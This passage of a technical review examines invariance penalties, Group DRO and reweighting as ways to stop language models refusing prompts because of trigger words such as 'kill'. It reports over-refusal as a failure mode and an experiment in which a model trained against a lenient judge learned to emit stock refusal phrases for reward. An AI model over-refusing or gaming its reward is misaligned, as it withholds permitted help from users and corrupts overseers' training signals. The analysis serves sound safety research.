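A dataset's existing divisions may not differ in the right way either. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 2021 study by Dranker and colleagues of the sentence-pair task MultiNLI. In that study, IRM helped little when the environments were the dataset's own genres, and more when the researchers built environments that differed in how common a known bias was. Building such environments requires knowing the bias first, which removes much of IRM's advantage over Group DRO.

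A red-team set and a log of user questions probably differ in how often "kill" accompanies harm. Zhou and colleagues suggest a quick check: compute each feature's correlation with the label in every environment and look at the range. For refusals, a developer could run this on a whole vocabulary without choosing suspect words in advance. The penalty can't correct for words whose correlation hardly changes, including any that accompany harm in every source the developer has.

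### Failures with enough data

The penalties can fail even with varied environments and unlimited data. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) studied a model in which some features relate to the label in the same way in every environment and others vary. In the linear case, the IRM objective recovers the right predictor only if there are more environments than varying features. Otherwise, some predictor that uses the varying features satisfies the constraint and has a lower loss than the right one.

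For example, suppose "kill" is a better sign of harm in one environment and "bomb" is a better sign in the other. With the right weights, a sum of the two can be equally informative in both environments, so a model can use it and still satisfy the constraint, even though both words are spurious. *Which Words a Model Fears* found 60 words that push all eight of its models strongly towards refusal. If the links between these words and harm varied independently, the linear result would require at least 61 environments, though fewer would be enough if the links rose and fell together.

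For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses the right features on nearly all of the training data and behaves like ERM elsewhere. Its penalty is tiny, so it looks almost ideal in training, but its accuracy falls almost to zero if the spurious correlation reverses in a test environment far enough from the training ones. The argument extends to V-REx and similar penalties. It proves that such a predictor exists, not that gradient descent finds it. However, a large language model has the capacity to treat familiar prompts one way and unfamiliar ones another.

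Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found a failure in the approximation itself. Their example uses two yes-or-no signals, which can stand for a reading of intent and a trigger word. The reading is wrong 10% of the time in every environment. The trigger word is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment. The table gives the squared-error loss of the best solution to each objective.

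| Objective | First training environment | Second training environment | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with an extremely strong penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Ignoring both signals | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

IRMv1 relies on the word more than ERM does, and the reliance grows as the penalty gets stronger. This happens because the penalty only measures whether scaling all the scores in an environment would reduce the loss. The IRMv1 solution is slightly too confident when the two signals agree and not confident enough when they disagree. These errors cancel exactly in both training environments, so the gradient with respect to that scale is zero. Adding more environments doesn't help as long as the word is wrong less than 28% of the time in each.

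When Kamath and colleagues trained ordinary networks on coloured digits with these proportions, IRMv1 did about as badly as ERM. With the original proportions, it did much better than ERM. The failure therefore depends on the relative strength of the signals, which a developer wouldn't normally know.

With finite data, chance differences between samples also mean that probably no useful predictor is exactly invariant. When Kamath and colleagues shifted the error rates in three environments by at most half a percentage point, only a predictor that ignored the input satisfied the strict form of the constraint. A developer therefore needs a $\lambda$ large enough to matter but small enough to keep some useful features, and Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose one. Tuning $\lambda$ on validation data from the training environments favours the shortcut, because the shortcut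 works there. When Krueger and colleagues chose settings on such data, ERM, IRM and V-REx all scored about 52% on a benchmark version of the coloured digits.

### Tests on toxic comments and planted words

*Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (Adragna, Madras and colleagues, 2020) contains the older test closest to a lexical confound, which classified internet comments as toxic or not. The spurious attribute was whether a comment concerned a particular identity. It matched the toxicity label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time in the test environment. Both methods trained a linear classifier on fixed sentence embeddings.

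| Identity | ERM, training environments | IRM, training environments | ERM, reversed test | IRM, reversed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85.3% | 80.6% | 48.2% | 58.1% |
| Muslim | 84.7% | 81.1% | 48.6% | 57.0% |
| LGBTQ | 84.4% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 60.5% |
| Neurodiverse | 83.0% | 80.3% | 63.0% | 62.5% |

IRM gained 5 to 10 points for three identities and nothing for the fourth. Adragna and colleagues estimated that a classifier free of the spurious correlation could reach about 80%, so most of the problem remained. The penalty also narrowed the gap in error rates between comments with and without the identity, measured separately for toxic and harmless comments. For comments about Black people, the gap fell from 49.6 to 29.8 points. Closing this gap would give the kind of equality proposed earlier for refusals.

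Part of IRM's improvement came from using comment length. Length has nothing to do with what makes a comment toxic, but it was related to toxicity in much the same way in both environments, so the penalty did not discourage the model from using it. The same could happen with refusal data. If every source of harmful prompts used longer or more carefully formatted requests than every source of benign ones, a model could rely on length or formatting instead of trigger words without incurring the penalty.

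Grunenwald and colleagues planted spurious features in three text-classification datasets: book reviews, news articles and film plots. In the version most like a trigger word, they inserted a token before words such as "the" and "of". The token agreed with the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and never in the test. They also created spurious links through a hidden common cause and biased selection of examples. IRM beat ERM in all nine combinations of dataset and mechanism, by 6.9 to 58.1 points on the reversed test, but did 2.2 to 11.7 points worse on data like the training data.

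These results are much better than the toxicity study's, but the setting was easier. The researchers built the environments around a shortcut they had planted, and they trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen language model. A linear layer leaves little room for the kind of non-linear solution that Rosenfeld and colleagues describe. Refusal training usually changes far more of the model. When Grunenwald and colleagues used actors' names, which carry some real information about a film, as the shortcut, they had to calibrate the strength of the penalty carefully. A word such as "untraceable", which is partly evidence of harm, would probably need the same care.

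### A model that refuses everything

A model that refuses every request behaves the same in every context, so a penalty on changes in behaviour doesn't affect it. Arjovsky and colleagues note more generally that a predictor that uses no features is invariant but weak.

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 harmful requests and words each one in several ways. A model that refuses everything makes no errors, so its average loss and its penalty are both zero, the lowest possible values. If the developer adds 1,000 benign requests, also in several wordings, the same model is wrong half the time. Its V-REx penalty is still zero because it is wrong equally often in every context, so only the ordinary loss on the benign prompts counts against it.

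The benign prompts also have to include alarming words. If they are all recipes and travel plans, a model can achieve a low loss by refusing anything that sounds dangerous and answering everything else. A stronger penalty makes this worse because it reduces the relative weight of the ordinary loss, the only part of the objective that favours answering.

### When one context is more reliable

V-REx has another flaw when one context is easier or has better feedback than the other. Call the contexts $a$ and $o$. Averaging the two losses instead of adding them, and writing out the variance, gives

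$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(R_a + R_o) + \tfrac{\lambda}{4}(R_a - R_o)^2$$

Suppose $R_a = 0.2$, $R_o = 0.8$ and $\lambda = 3$, which corresponds to $\beta = 6$ in the original formula. The average is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.27, so the V-REx objective is 0.77. If $R_a$ rises to 0.7, the average rises to 0.75 but the penalty falls to 0.0075. The objective therefore improves slightly, to about 0.76, even though the model has become much worse in one context and no better in the other.

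The derivatives show when this happens:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial R_a} = \tfrac12 - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}(R_o - R_a) = -0.4, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial R_o} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}(R_o - R_a) = 1.4$$

The objective falls when $R_o$ falls, as it should, but when $\lambda$ exceeds $1/(R_o - R_a)$, which is 1.67 here, it also falls when $R_a$ rises. Improving the bad context still reduces the objective more, if the model can do it, since lowering $R_o$ to 0.3 would bring the objective down to about 0.26. The danger is that if the bad context is hard to improve and $R_o$ stays at 0.8, the objective reaches its minimum of 0.72 when $R_a$ rises to 0.47.

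Raising the lower loss was right on the coloured digits because that loss came from a shortcut. The penalty depends only on the two losses, so it also raises the lower loss when the model isn't using a shortcut.

### Anchoring the penalty

Wang, Yao and colleagues made this argument about safety training in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (May 2026; also at ICML) and proposed a one-sided penalty, Anchor Invariance Regularization (AIR). They tested an invariance penalty directly on how a language model handles harmful requests.

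AIR treats one context as the anchor, usually a format that a simple rule can grade, such as a multiple-choice question. The others are open-ended requests that a model has to judge, which makes the feedback less reliable. The penalty is

$$\Omega_{\text{AIR}} = \sum_{c \neq a} \big(R_c - \mathrm{sg}[R_a]\big)^2$$

The stop-gradient operator sg tells the training software to treat $R_a$ as a constant when it computes gradients. For one open context $o$, the gradient with respect to the model's parameters is then

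$$\nabla_\theta\, \Omega_{\text{AIR}} = 2\,(R_o - R_a)\, \nabla_\theta R_o$$

There is no $\nabla_\theta R_a$ term, so the penalty never rewards a step merely for making the anchor worse. In the example, an AIR weight of 0.75 pulls the open context down exactly as hard as V-REx did:

| Penalty | Change in objective per unit of $R_a$ | Change in objective per unit of $R_o$ |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx, $\lambda = 3$ | −0.4 | 1.4 |
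| AIR, weight 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

The 0.5 comes from the average loss, which now also favours improving the anchor. The anchor can still get worse indirectly because both contexts share the same parameters.

AIR has a flaw that mirrors that of V-REx. If the open context has the lower loss, $R_o - R_a$ is negative and the penalty raises the open context's loss. Wang and colleagues intend this, because a suspiciously high reward on an open-ended prompt may mean the model is exploiting the judge. But if the anchor is simply harder, perhaps because the model is bad at multiple-choice questions, AIR makes good open-ended behaviour worse.

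### The experiment

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B on a mixture of safety, moral reasoning and mathematics. For safety, they took harmful requests from AdvBench and turned each into a set of prompts with the same intent, some in a checkable format and some in adversarial framings designed to get a model to comply. The model wrote three answers to each prompt. A separate frozen copy of Qwen-2.5-14B judged the open-ended answers during training, and GPT-4.1 did so in the final test. The in-distribution and out-of-distribution sets came from different generating models and different ways of constructing prompts.

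The main measure counts a set of prompts as correct only if the model handles every one correctly. Wang and colleagues tried each penalty with GRPO and with GSPO, a related method that compares the old and new models on whole answers. These are the results on safety.

| Training | In distribution: prompts correct | In distribution: whole sets correct | Out of distribution: prompts correct | Out of distribution: whole sets correct |
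|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 96.9% | 71.2% | 73.0% | 13.7% |
| GRPO with V-REx | 82.2% | 35.4% | 62.3% | 8.8% |
| GRPO with AIR | 98.5% | 84.6% | 88.2% | 60.8% |
| GSPO | 97.0% | 70.2% | 70.6% | 16.7% |
| GSPO with V-REx | 85.8% | 33.2% | 67.2% | 12.7% |
| GSPO with AIR | 99.8% | 98.1% | 93.1% | 63.7% |

All six runs used the same sets of prompts, so extra data doesn't explain the differences between them. GRPO without a penalty got 97% of familiar prompts right but still failed on more than a quarter of the sets. Under new framings it failed on 86% of the sets, and AIR reduced that to 39%.

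The out-of-distribution percentages are consistent with 102 sets, which gives the 60.8% a standard error of about 5 points. AIR's gain is far larger than that. The gap between plain GRPO and V-REx is five sets and could be chance. In distribution, V-REx's decline is much too large to be sampling noise, but those two figures, 35.4% and 33.2%, may come from a different calculation or test set because, unlike every other safety score in that column, they don't correspond to a whole number of sets out of 104.

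In moral reasoning, V-REx with GRPO lowered the share of correct in-distribution sets from 34.3% to 7.2%, and AIR raised it to 59.9%. In mathematics, V-REx lowered the share only from 64.6% to 60.7%, and AIR left it almost unchanged at 63.7%. Wang and colleagues point out that most mathematics answers can be checked automatically, so V-REx has little difference in reliability to mishandle. The smaller drop in mathematics fits their explanation, but the published accuracies combine anchors and open-ended prompts, so they don't show whether accuracy on the anchors fell.

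Another test replaced the judge for open-ended prompts with a rule that gave full reward to any answer containing a stock refusal phrase, but kept the reliable checks on the anchors. The model trained with plain GRPO learned to produce the phrases and scored badly on safety under a stricter judge. The model trained with AIR also earned the easy reward, but its answers were much safer. The safety classifiers described earlier have a similar weakness, because they pass harmful answers that begin with an apology. A few checkable prompts may protect training against such a judge.

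They also found that the model's hidden states for prompts with the same intent lay closer together after training with AIR than with GRPO. Their average distance from the centre of the set was 71.5 with AIR and 86.5 with GRPO. They interpret this as the model representing intent. But the distances would also shrink if the model represented all requests more alike, and the comparison leaves out distances between different intents, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

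### Over-refusal and the tuning of V-REx

The study did not measure over-refusal. Its safety prompts were all harmful, so a model that refused every one in every framing would have received a perfect safety score. The moral and mathematical questions kept the model from refusing everything, but mathematics problems rarely sound dangerous. A model that refused any prompt with alarming vocabulary could therefore have done well on all three parts, and the results don't rule out that AIR moved the model in that direction.

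The V-REx baseline is also hard to assess. Wang and colleagues tried several weights for AIR, found the best balance between about 0.0008 and 0.001, and chose 0.0008. For V-REx, they give no weight and describe no search for one. They also report no repeated runs. The weight matters because, in theory, V-REx favours worsening the anchor only if $\lambda$ exceeds one divided by the gap between the two losses. Rewards on the open-ended safety prompts ranged from −2 to 3.75. If the anchors used the same range, the gap could not exceed 5.75, so $\lambda$ would have to be more than 0.17, over 200 times the weight used for AIR. This threshold is only a rough guide because GRPO rescales its rewards. Still, either V-REx had a far stronger penalty than AIR or something other than the two-context flaw caused much of its decline. A smaller weight might have done no harm, since V-REx with a weight of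 zero is the same as GRPO.

AIR's advantage over plain GRPO doesn't depend on that baseline. It is good evidence that a one-sided penalty can reduce missed refusals when someone rewords a harmful request, but reducing over-refusal would take different sets of prompts. For a benign request, such as stopping a frozen Python process, the anchor could be the plain wording and the open version could use "kill". For a harmful request, the anchor would be the version with "kill", which a model that overreacts to the word already refuses, and the open version would be the paraphrase, which the model may miss. In both cases, the penalty would pull the model's behaviour on the version it gets wrong towards its behaviour on the one it gets right.

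Nobody appears to have tested AIR on sets like these. The most similar method is the consistency penalty in DeShortcut-Align, which a later section covers along with ordinary training on matched prompts. The main attraction of IRM and V-REx was that a developer needed to know only where each prompt came from. AIR loses this advantage because someone has to write several versions of the same request and know which version the model can already handle. Methods that infer environments from unlabelled data, also covered later, try to reduce the labelling.

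## How the methods compare with tuned ordinary training

The fourth premise was that a group-robust objective does better than tuned ERM. On safety prompts, V-REx did worse than the same reinforcement learning without the V-REx penalty. Nobody appears to have compared Group DRO with tuned ERM on refusals, so the evidence for that comparison comes from image and text classifiers. Two of the text tasks involve misleading words or subjects, so they are the closest substitute for a refusal test.

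### What a fair comparison needs

Group DRO's advantage over ERM depends heavily on who trained the ERM model. Sagawa and colleagues (2019) published tuned results for both methods on Waterbirds and CelebA. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky et al., 2021) repeated the comparison to test whether balancing could replace Group DRO. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim et al., 2025) reprints a third set of results from the benchmark study *Change is Hard* (2023), and Jo and colleagues give a fourth. The table shows worst-group accuracy, with ERM before each arrow and Group DRO after it.

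| Results from | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | 63.7% → 91.4% | 47.8% → 88.9% |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% → 87.1% | 79.7% → 86.9% |
| *Change is Hard* | 69.1% → 78.6% | 62.6% → 89.0% |
| Jo and colleagues | 62.6% → 90.6% | 47.7% → 89.3% |

On CelebA, the four Group DRO results are within 2.4 points of each other, while the ERM results differ by up to 32 points. A 41-point gain over ERM therefore depends more on the ERM run than on Group DRO.

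A fair comparison first requires an equal search budget for each method. Suppose two methods are equally good and their scores vary across settings with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 50 settings for one method will score about 2.2 points higher on average than the best of five for the other. The real spread can be much larger. When Idrissi and colleagues balanced one text dataset by class, the scores of their five best settings out of 50 ranged from 52.6% to 68.3%.

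Each setting also needs several runs with different random seeds. On CelebA, ERM's worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.7 points over five runs of the same setting, so a 2-point difference between two single runs is too small to distinguish from random variation.

Researchers should choose the final model by the same rule for every method, preferably worst-group accuracy on validation data. In their 2026 reproducibility study, Delzer and Bender chose the uncorrected ERM models by average accuracy but the corrected ones by a measure that counts every group equally. This is reasonable for studying how to repair a biased model, but it doesn't test the corrected models against tuned ERM.

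Group DRO uses group labels in training, so it should also be compared with ERM that uses those labels to balance the groups. If Group DRO does no better than plain ERM, labelling the training data was wasted effort. If it beats plain ERM but not balanced ERM, the labels helped but the adaptive weights added nothing. People often confuse these two findings, but only the first means a developer can skip the labelling.

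### How balancing works

Balancing makes every group count equally, whatever its size. If there are $N$ examples in $m$ groups and group $g$ contains $n_g$ of them, each example in that group gets the weight

$$w_g = \frac{N}{m\, n_g}$$

In the invented dataset of 10,000 prompts, the weights are:

| Group | Prompts | Weight of each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with the word | 4,500 | 0.56 |
| Harmful, without the word | 500 | 5 |
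| Benign, with the word | 100 | 25 |
| Benign, without the word | 4,900 | 0.51 |

Each group's weights add up to 2,500, so the word no longer predicts harm in the weighted data.

A developer can multiply each prompt's loss by its weight or draw prompts in proportion to their weights. Idrissi and colleagues use weighted drawing, which they call reweighting. Subsampling instead discards prompts until every group is as small as the smallest, which here would leave only 400 prompts. Weighted drawing keeps every prompt available, but 10,000 draws would include each of the 100 rare prompts about 25 times and only about 40% of the prompts in the two large groups.

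Balancing only the classes requires no attribute labels. It would change nothing in this dataset, because half of the prompts are already harmful. Lu and colleagues follow a recipe with 20,000 ordinary prompts and 1,000 harmful ones. Class balancing there would raise the harmful prompts' share of the objective from about 5% to 50%, which would probably reduce missed refusals but make over-refusal worse.

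### The 2021 comparison

Idrissi and colleagues met all these requirements. For every method and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of learning rate, weight penalty and batch size, training five models with each. They chose the combination and stopping point with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data.

The tasks were Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In CivilComments, the model classifies about 269,000 online comments as toxic or not, and the misleading attribute is whether a comment concerns an identity, such as being female, Muslim or LGBT. About 16% of comments that concern an identity are toxic, compared with 8% of the rest. A classifier can therefore learn to treat the identity as a sign of toxicity, much as a language model can learn to treat "kill" as a sign of harm.

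The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over five runs.

| Training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ERM | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Classes reweighted | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Classes subsampled | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| Groups reweighted | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
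| Groups subsampled | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Group DRO beats plain ERM by 7 points on average, so using group labels in training helped. It beats the two forms of balanced ERM, group reweighting and group subsampling, by only 1.7 to 2.1 points, all from MultiNLI. On the other three tasks, Group DRO and group reweighting both average 81.3%, while group subsampling averages 82.2%. Idrissi and colleagues found no statistically significant difference among the three methods on any of those tasks.

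On CivilComments, group reweighting raised worst-group accuracy by 10.7 points over plain ERM, and Group DRO raised it by 8.6. Reweighting the classes alone, which needs no identity labels in training, raised it by 6.2. More than half of the improvement was therefore available by giving more weight to toxic comments, which make up only 11% of the data. Class reweighting would not provide this gain on a refusal dataset with equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts.

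Subsampling the classes was the only form of balancing that did harm. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that it may discard too many examples from the smallest groups. Subsampling the groups avoids this and was also the fastest method, taking 5 minutes per pass compared with 39 for Group DRO.

### The exception with negation words

MultiNLI matters more for refusals than its place as one task in four suggests, because it contains a true lexical confound. If the second sentence of a pair contains "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing", the pair is a contradiction 76% of the time, compared with 30% otherwise. Group DRO's advantage over balancing here is not a fluke of one study:

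| Results from | Plain ERM | Balanced ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 67.6% | 69.6% | 78.0% |
| *Change is Hard* | 66.8% | 72.3% | 76.0% |

The balanced figure from *Change is Hard* comes from a resampling method that Park and colleagues list as a remedy for class imbalance. MultiNLI's three classes are already the same size, so the 5.5-point gain suggests the method resampled by group. The order also reverses on CivilComments in that study, where resampling reaches 73.3%, Group DRO 70.6% and plain ERM 63.7%.

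Idrissi and colleagues attribute the exception to how rare the negation words are. Only 7% of the pairs contain one, so a model gains little by relying on them and has to learn other features anyway. Balancing removes the correlation completely but leaves much of the data unused. Subsampling keeps only 9,126 of about 206,000 pairs. Reweighting gives an entailment pair (one whose second sentence follows from the first) about 44 times as much weight if it contains a negation word, so in a few passes the model sees the same 1,521 pairs repeatedly and misses many of the rest. Group DRO is more flexible because it raises a group's weight only as far as the group's loss requires.

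They present this as a conjecture. Entailment pairs with a negation word may instead be harder, in which case equal weights would correct too little rather than too much. A search over fixed group weights, which the study did not include, could help to distinguish these explanations. If the best weights fell between those of plain and balanced ERM, that would support their explanation. If the best weights favoured the rare pairs even more than balancing does, difficulty would be the more likely cause. In both cases, ERM with well-chosen fixed weights might match Group DRO.

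When the attribute is a single trigger word, real refusal data is probably closer to MultiNLI than to the invented dataset in how often the attribute appears. In the invented dataset, 46% of the prompts contain the word, but "kill" is unlikely to appear in more than a few percent of the requests a model trains on. If the attribute were "contains any word from a long list of alarming words", the share would be much higher, perhaps closer to CivilComments, where 40% of the comments concern an identity and balancing does just as well as group DRO. Group DRO is therefore worth trying on refusals when the attribute is one fairly rare word, though these results don't show that it would perform best.

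### Group labels for choosing the model

All the accuracies in the 2021 table, including those for plain ERM, depend on a validation set with group labels. Idrissi and colleagues also chose models by average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels. This table shows how that choice affected worst-group accuracy, averaged over the four tasks.

| Training | Chosen by worst group | Chosen by average accuracy |
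|---|---|---|
| Plain ERM | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Groups reweighted | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Groups subsampled | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% |

A developer who labels only the validation set and trains with plain ERM gets 73.5%, compared with 65.6% for one who labels the whole training set, uses Group DRO and picks the model with the best average. Labeling the validation set also takes far less work, since the earlier estimate was that about 900 prompts would cover four groups. For refusals, it makes sense to label validation prompts first, and training prompts only if the budget allows.

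The validation set still has to contain enough of the rare prompts. Delzer and Bender's validation sets had only two images in each small group on most tasks, so accuracy on such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. On one task, classifying faces as smiling or not, Group DRO with correct labels had a worst-group accuracy of 4.8%, compared with 7.3% for the uncorrected model. With labels from an automatic tool, it reached 40.8%, even though only 20% of the images the tool put in one of the small groups belonged there. The worse labels are unlikely to have caused the improvement, and Delzer and Bender suspect that choosing models on so few images made the results erratic.

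### Later benchmarks and recent studies

Two benchmark suites from about the same time, DomainBed and *WILDS*, tested a wider range of methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz presented DomainBed in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, and Koh, Sagawa and colleagues built *WILDS*. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) summarizes the results as showing that none of the robust methods improved on ERM in most cases. The tie at about 52% between ERM, IRM and V-REx on coloured digits, mentioned earlier, came from DomainBed.

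The DomainBed result concerns plain ERM and is harsher than what Idrissi and colleagues found, but the tasks differ. DomainBed tests a model on environments missing from the training data, so reweighting the groups already in that data can't be expected to help much. A developer worried about benign prompts containing "kill" usually has some examples of them, but too few.

The studies of 2025 and 2026 add new methods and harder conditions, but they rarely compare those methods with plain ERM, resampling and Group DRO. Park and colleagues include all three. Their method adds a penalty to a worst-group loss. The penalty is based on differences between the groups' average internal representations, and it discourages the classifier from relying on features that separate groups of the same class. On the two text tasks, the method reached 74.0% on CivilComments and 76.8% on MultiNLI, only 0.7 and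 0.8 points above the better of resampling and Group DRO. These gains are about the size of the variation between runs.

Larger differences appear in their experiments on coloured digits, when groups are extremely small or missing:

| Training data | Plain ERM | Resampling | Group DRO | Park and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour matches label 80% of the time | 30.9% | 72.2% | 73.1% | 73.6% |
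| Colour matches label 95% of the time | 10.1% | 70.7% | 70.7% | 72.8% |
| Colour matches label 99% of the time | 8.5% | 45.4% | 38.7% | 56.0% |
| One group missing | 9.7% | 16.3% | 44.1% | 59.6% |

Balancing and Group DRO perform about equally well until the correlation reaches 99%, where both get much worse. With one group missing, Group DRO does far better than resampling, although resampling's result varied by 13 points between runs. Groups can be missing in safety data too; the classifier dataset, for example, had no harmful answers that contained refusals. For refusals, a developer could probably fill such a gap by writing prompts, which isn't possible on a fixed benchmark.

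Delzer and Bender's experiments were also small, with 800 training images and eight in each minority group on most tasks. They applied each correction to an already trained, biased model. Averaged over nine tasks, worst-group accuracy was 22% before correction, 48% after Group DRO, and 36% after retraining only the last layer on a balanced subset of the images.

Group DRO came out ahead of balancing overall, but the balanced version was at a large disadvantage. It could adjust only the last layer, and on most tasks it used just 32 images. The model already classified nearly all of them correctly, so there was little loss left to reduce. On the one task with 93 images per group, last-layer balancing scored 70.8% and Group DRO scored 66.7%. The study did not test balanced ERM on the whole network.

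The best method in that study, which averaged 63%, changed the data by generating versions of the training images that switched the misleading feature but kept the true one. A classifier trained on unbiased data, standing in for a human expert, then checked these images, so the method needed supervision that the others did not have. For refusals, the closest equivalent to generating these images is writing benign prompts that keep the alarming word.

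In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, which the previous section drew on for its results about environments, Zhou and colleagues also tested Group DRO. These are worst-group accuracies on their two photograph tasks:

| Task and data | Plain ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, strong spurious correlation | 76% | 85% |
| CelebA, weakened correlation | 89% | 91% |
| Waterbirds, strong spurious correlation | 68% | 79% |
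| Waterbirds, weakened correlation | 84% | 87% |

Plain ERM on the better data outperformed Group DRO on the worse data by 4 to 5 points. On the better data, Group DRO's lead over ERM shrank from about 10 points to 2 or 3. This comparison also leaves out balanced ERM.

For the paper's main theorem, Zhou and colleagues construct data in which a spurious feature's link to the label changes visibly between environments, while the reliable signal is a combination of a few features hidden among many. An exhaustive search can find that combination from a manageable number of examples, but any efficient algorithm that found it would also solve a search problem that they assume is hard. Collecting data that identify the right rule therefore does not guarantee that training will find it.

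This limit applies equally to ERM, Group DRO and invariance penalties. It is a worst-case result that rests on an unproven assumption. It is also less worrying for a pretrained language model, which probably doesn't have to learn to detect intent from scratch. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, all eight models already separated most harmful prompts from safe ones that shared the same word.

None of these studies overturns the 2021 result. Group DRO usually beats plain ERM when the group labels are good, but it reliably beats balanced ERM only on MultiNLI. Errors in the data can matter more than the choice between Group DRO and balanced ERM. When Jo and colleagues corrected three mislabelled bird species in Waterbirds, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% to 94.1%, a bigger change than the gap between the two methods on that task.

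### Why reweighting can end where ERM ends

Zhai and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for such ties. Plain ERM, reweighted ERM and Group DRO all minimize a weighted sum of the training losses, with weights that may change at each step. Under certain conditions, all methods of this kind end at the same model.

The simplest case is a linear model with more parameters than training examples, trained on squared error. Each step of gradient descent is

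$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^{(t)}\big(\langle \theta^{(t)}, x_i\rangle - y_i\big)\,x_i$$

where $x_i$ is an example's features, $y_i$ is its target, $q_i^{(t)}$ is its current weight and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The proof has three steps:

1. Each update adds multiples of the training inputs $x_i$ to the parameters. The total change since the start is therefore also a sum of multiples of those inputs, whatever the weights were.
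2. If no input is a combination of the others, exactly one such sum fits all $n$ examples perfectly, because there are $n$ equations and $n$ unknown multiples.
3. If training continues until every example has zero loss, the model must end at that one solution.

The weights affect the path and speed of training but not the solution it reaches. Zhai and colleagues also prove that the loss reaches zero if the learning rate is small enough and every weight converges to a positive value.

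The invented dataset shows why this matters. Take the 4,600 prompts that contain the trigger word, with a target of +1 for refusing and −1 for answering. Give a linear model one feature for the word and one private feature for each prompt, which allows it to memorize that prompt. Starting from zero, the solution that fits everything gives the word a coefficient of

$$\theta_{\text{word}} = \frac{4500 - 100}{4600 + 1} \approx 0.956$$

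A new prompt has no private feature, so if it contains the word, its score is 0.956, which is nearly a full refusal even if the prompt is benign. The model has memorized the 100 exceptions but still treats the word as a reason to refuse. This example has no feature for intent, so it shows only how much the word ends up affecting the score.

With balanced weights, training ends at exactly the same coefficient as under plain ERM but takes nearly 400 times as long to get halfway there. The harmful and benign prompts at first push the word's coefficient equally hard in opposite directions, so it rises only as the model memorizes the 100 benign prompts. Balancing can therefore help a great deal if training stops before the coefficient has risen far, but it makes little difference otherwise.

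The theorem does not apply to subsampling, because subsampling gives the discarded prompts a weight of zero, which removes their equations. With 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, the coefficient is $(100 - 100)/(200 + 1) = 0$, however long training lasts.

Idrissi and colleagues saw roughly this pattern when they did not allow early stopping or strong weight penalties. Average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points with group reweighting and by 10.3 with Group DRO, but by only 1.5 with group subsampling. Plain ERM also lost 9.4 points, which left Group DRO 6.1 points ahead of it. The theorem describes the limit of unlimited training, and these networks may not have been close to it.

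The argument extends to some neural networks. When a fully connected network is extremely wide, training changes each parameter so little that the network behaves almost like a linear model. Zhai and colleagues prove that the predictions of a reweighted network and an ERM network converge as the width grows. Penalizing large parameters makes a difference only if the penalty noticeably worsens the fit to the training data. If the training loss still falls below $\epsilon$, the predictions differ from those of ordinary ERM on the order of $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. This agrees with the 2019 experiments, in which Group DRO needed a very strong penalty or early stopping to do well on CelebA.

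Classifiers usually train on logistic loss, which approaches zero without reaching it, so the parameters keep growing. For a linear model, the direction of the parameter vector converges to the one with the widest margin around the decision boundary, however the training examples are weighted. Zhai and colleagues do not prove this for wide networks trained without a penalty, because the linear approximation fails as the parameters grow.

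### Whether fine-tuning meets the conditions

Fine-tuning a language model for refusals usually involves far more parameters than examples, as the theorem requires, but most of the other conditions fail:

- Training normally lasts a few passes, not until every example has almost no loss. Helpful answers are too varied for their loss to get near zero in that time.
- The models are transformers that start from pretrained parameters. Zhai and colleagues studied fully connected networks with a particular random starting point, and they acknowledge that results for networks that barely change in training may not carry over to others.
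- The loss is cross-entropy over tokens, for which they have no result on wide networks without a penalty.
- Group DRO can push an easy group's weight towards zero, while the theorem needs every weight to stay positive.

The theorem therefore leaves open whether Group DRO does better than ERM on refusals. It is more useful as a warning about long training on small safety sets. If a developer makes many passes over a few hundred prompts with stock refusals, the model can memorize the awkward prompts, and the benefit of any reweighting may fade. This would affect balanced ERM and Group DRO alike, so it is no reason to prefer one to the other. Because the final solution depends on the examples and the starting point but not on how the examples are weighted, Zhai and colleagues recommend collecting or generating more training data, or starting from a better pretrained model.

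## Ordinary training on matched benign prompts

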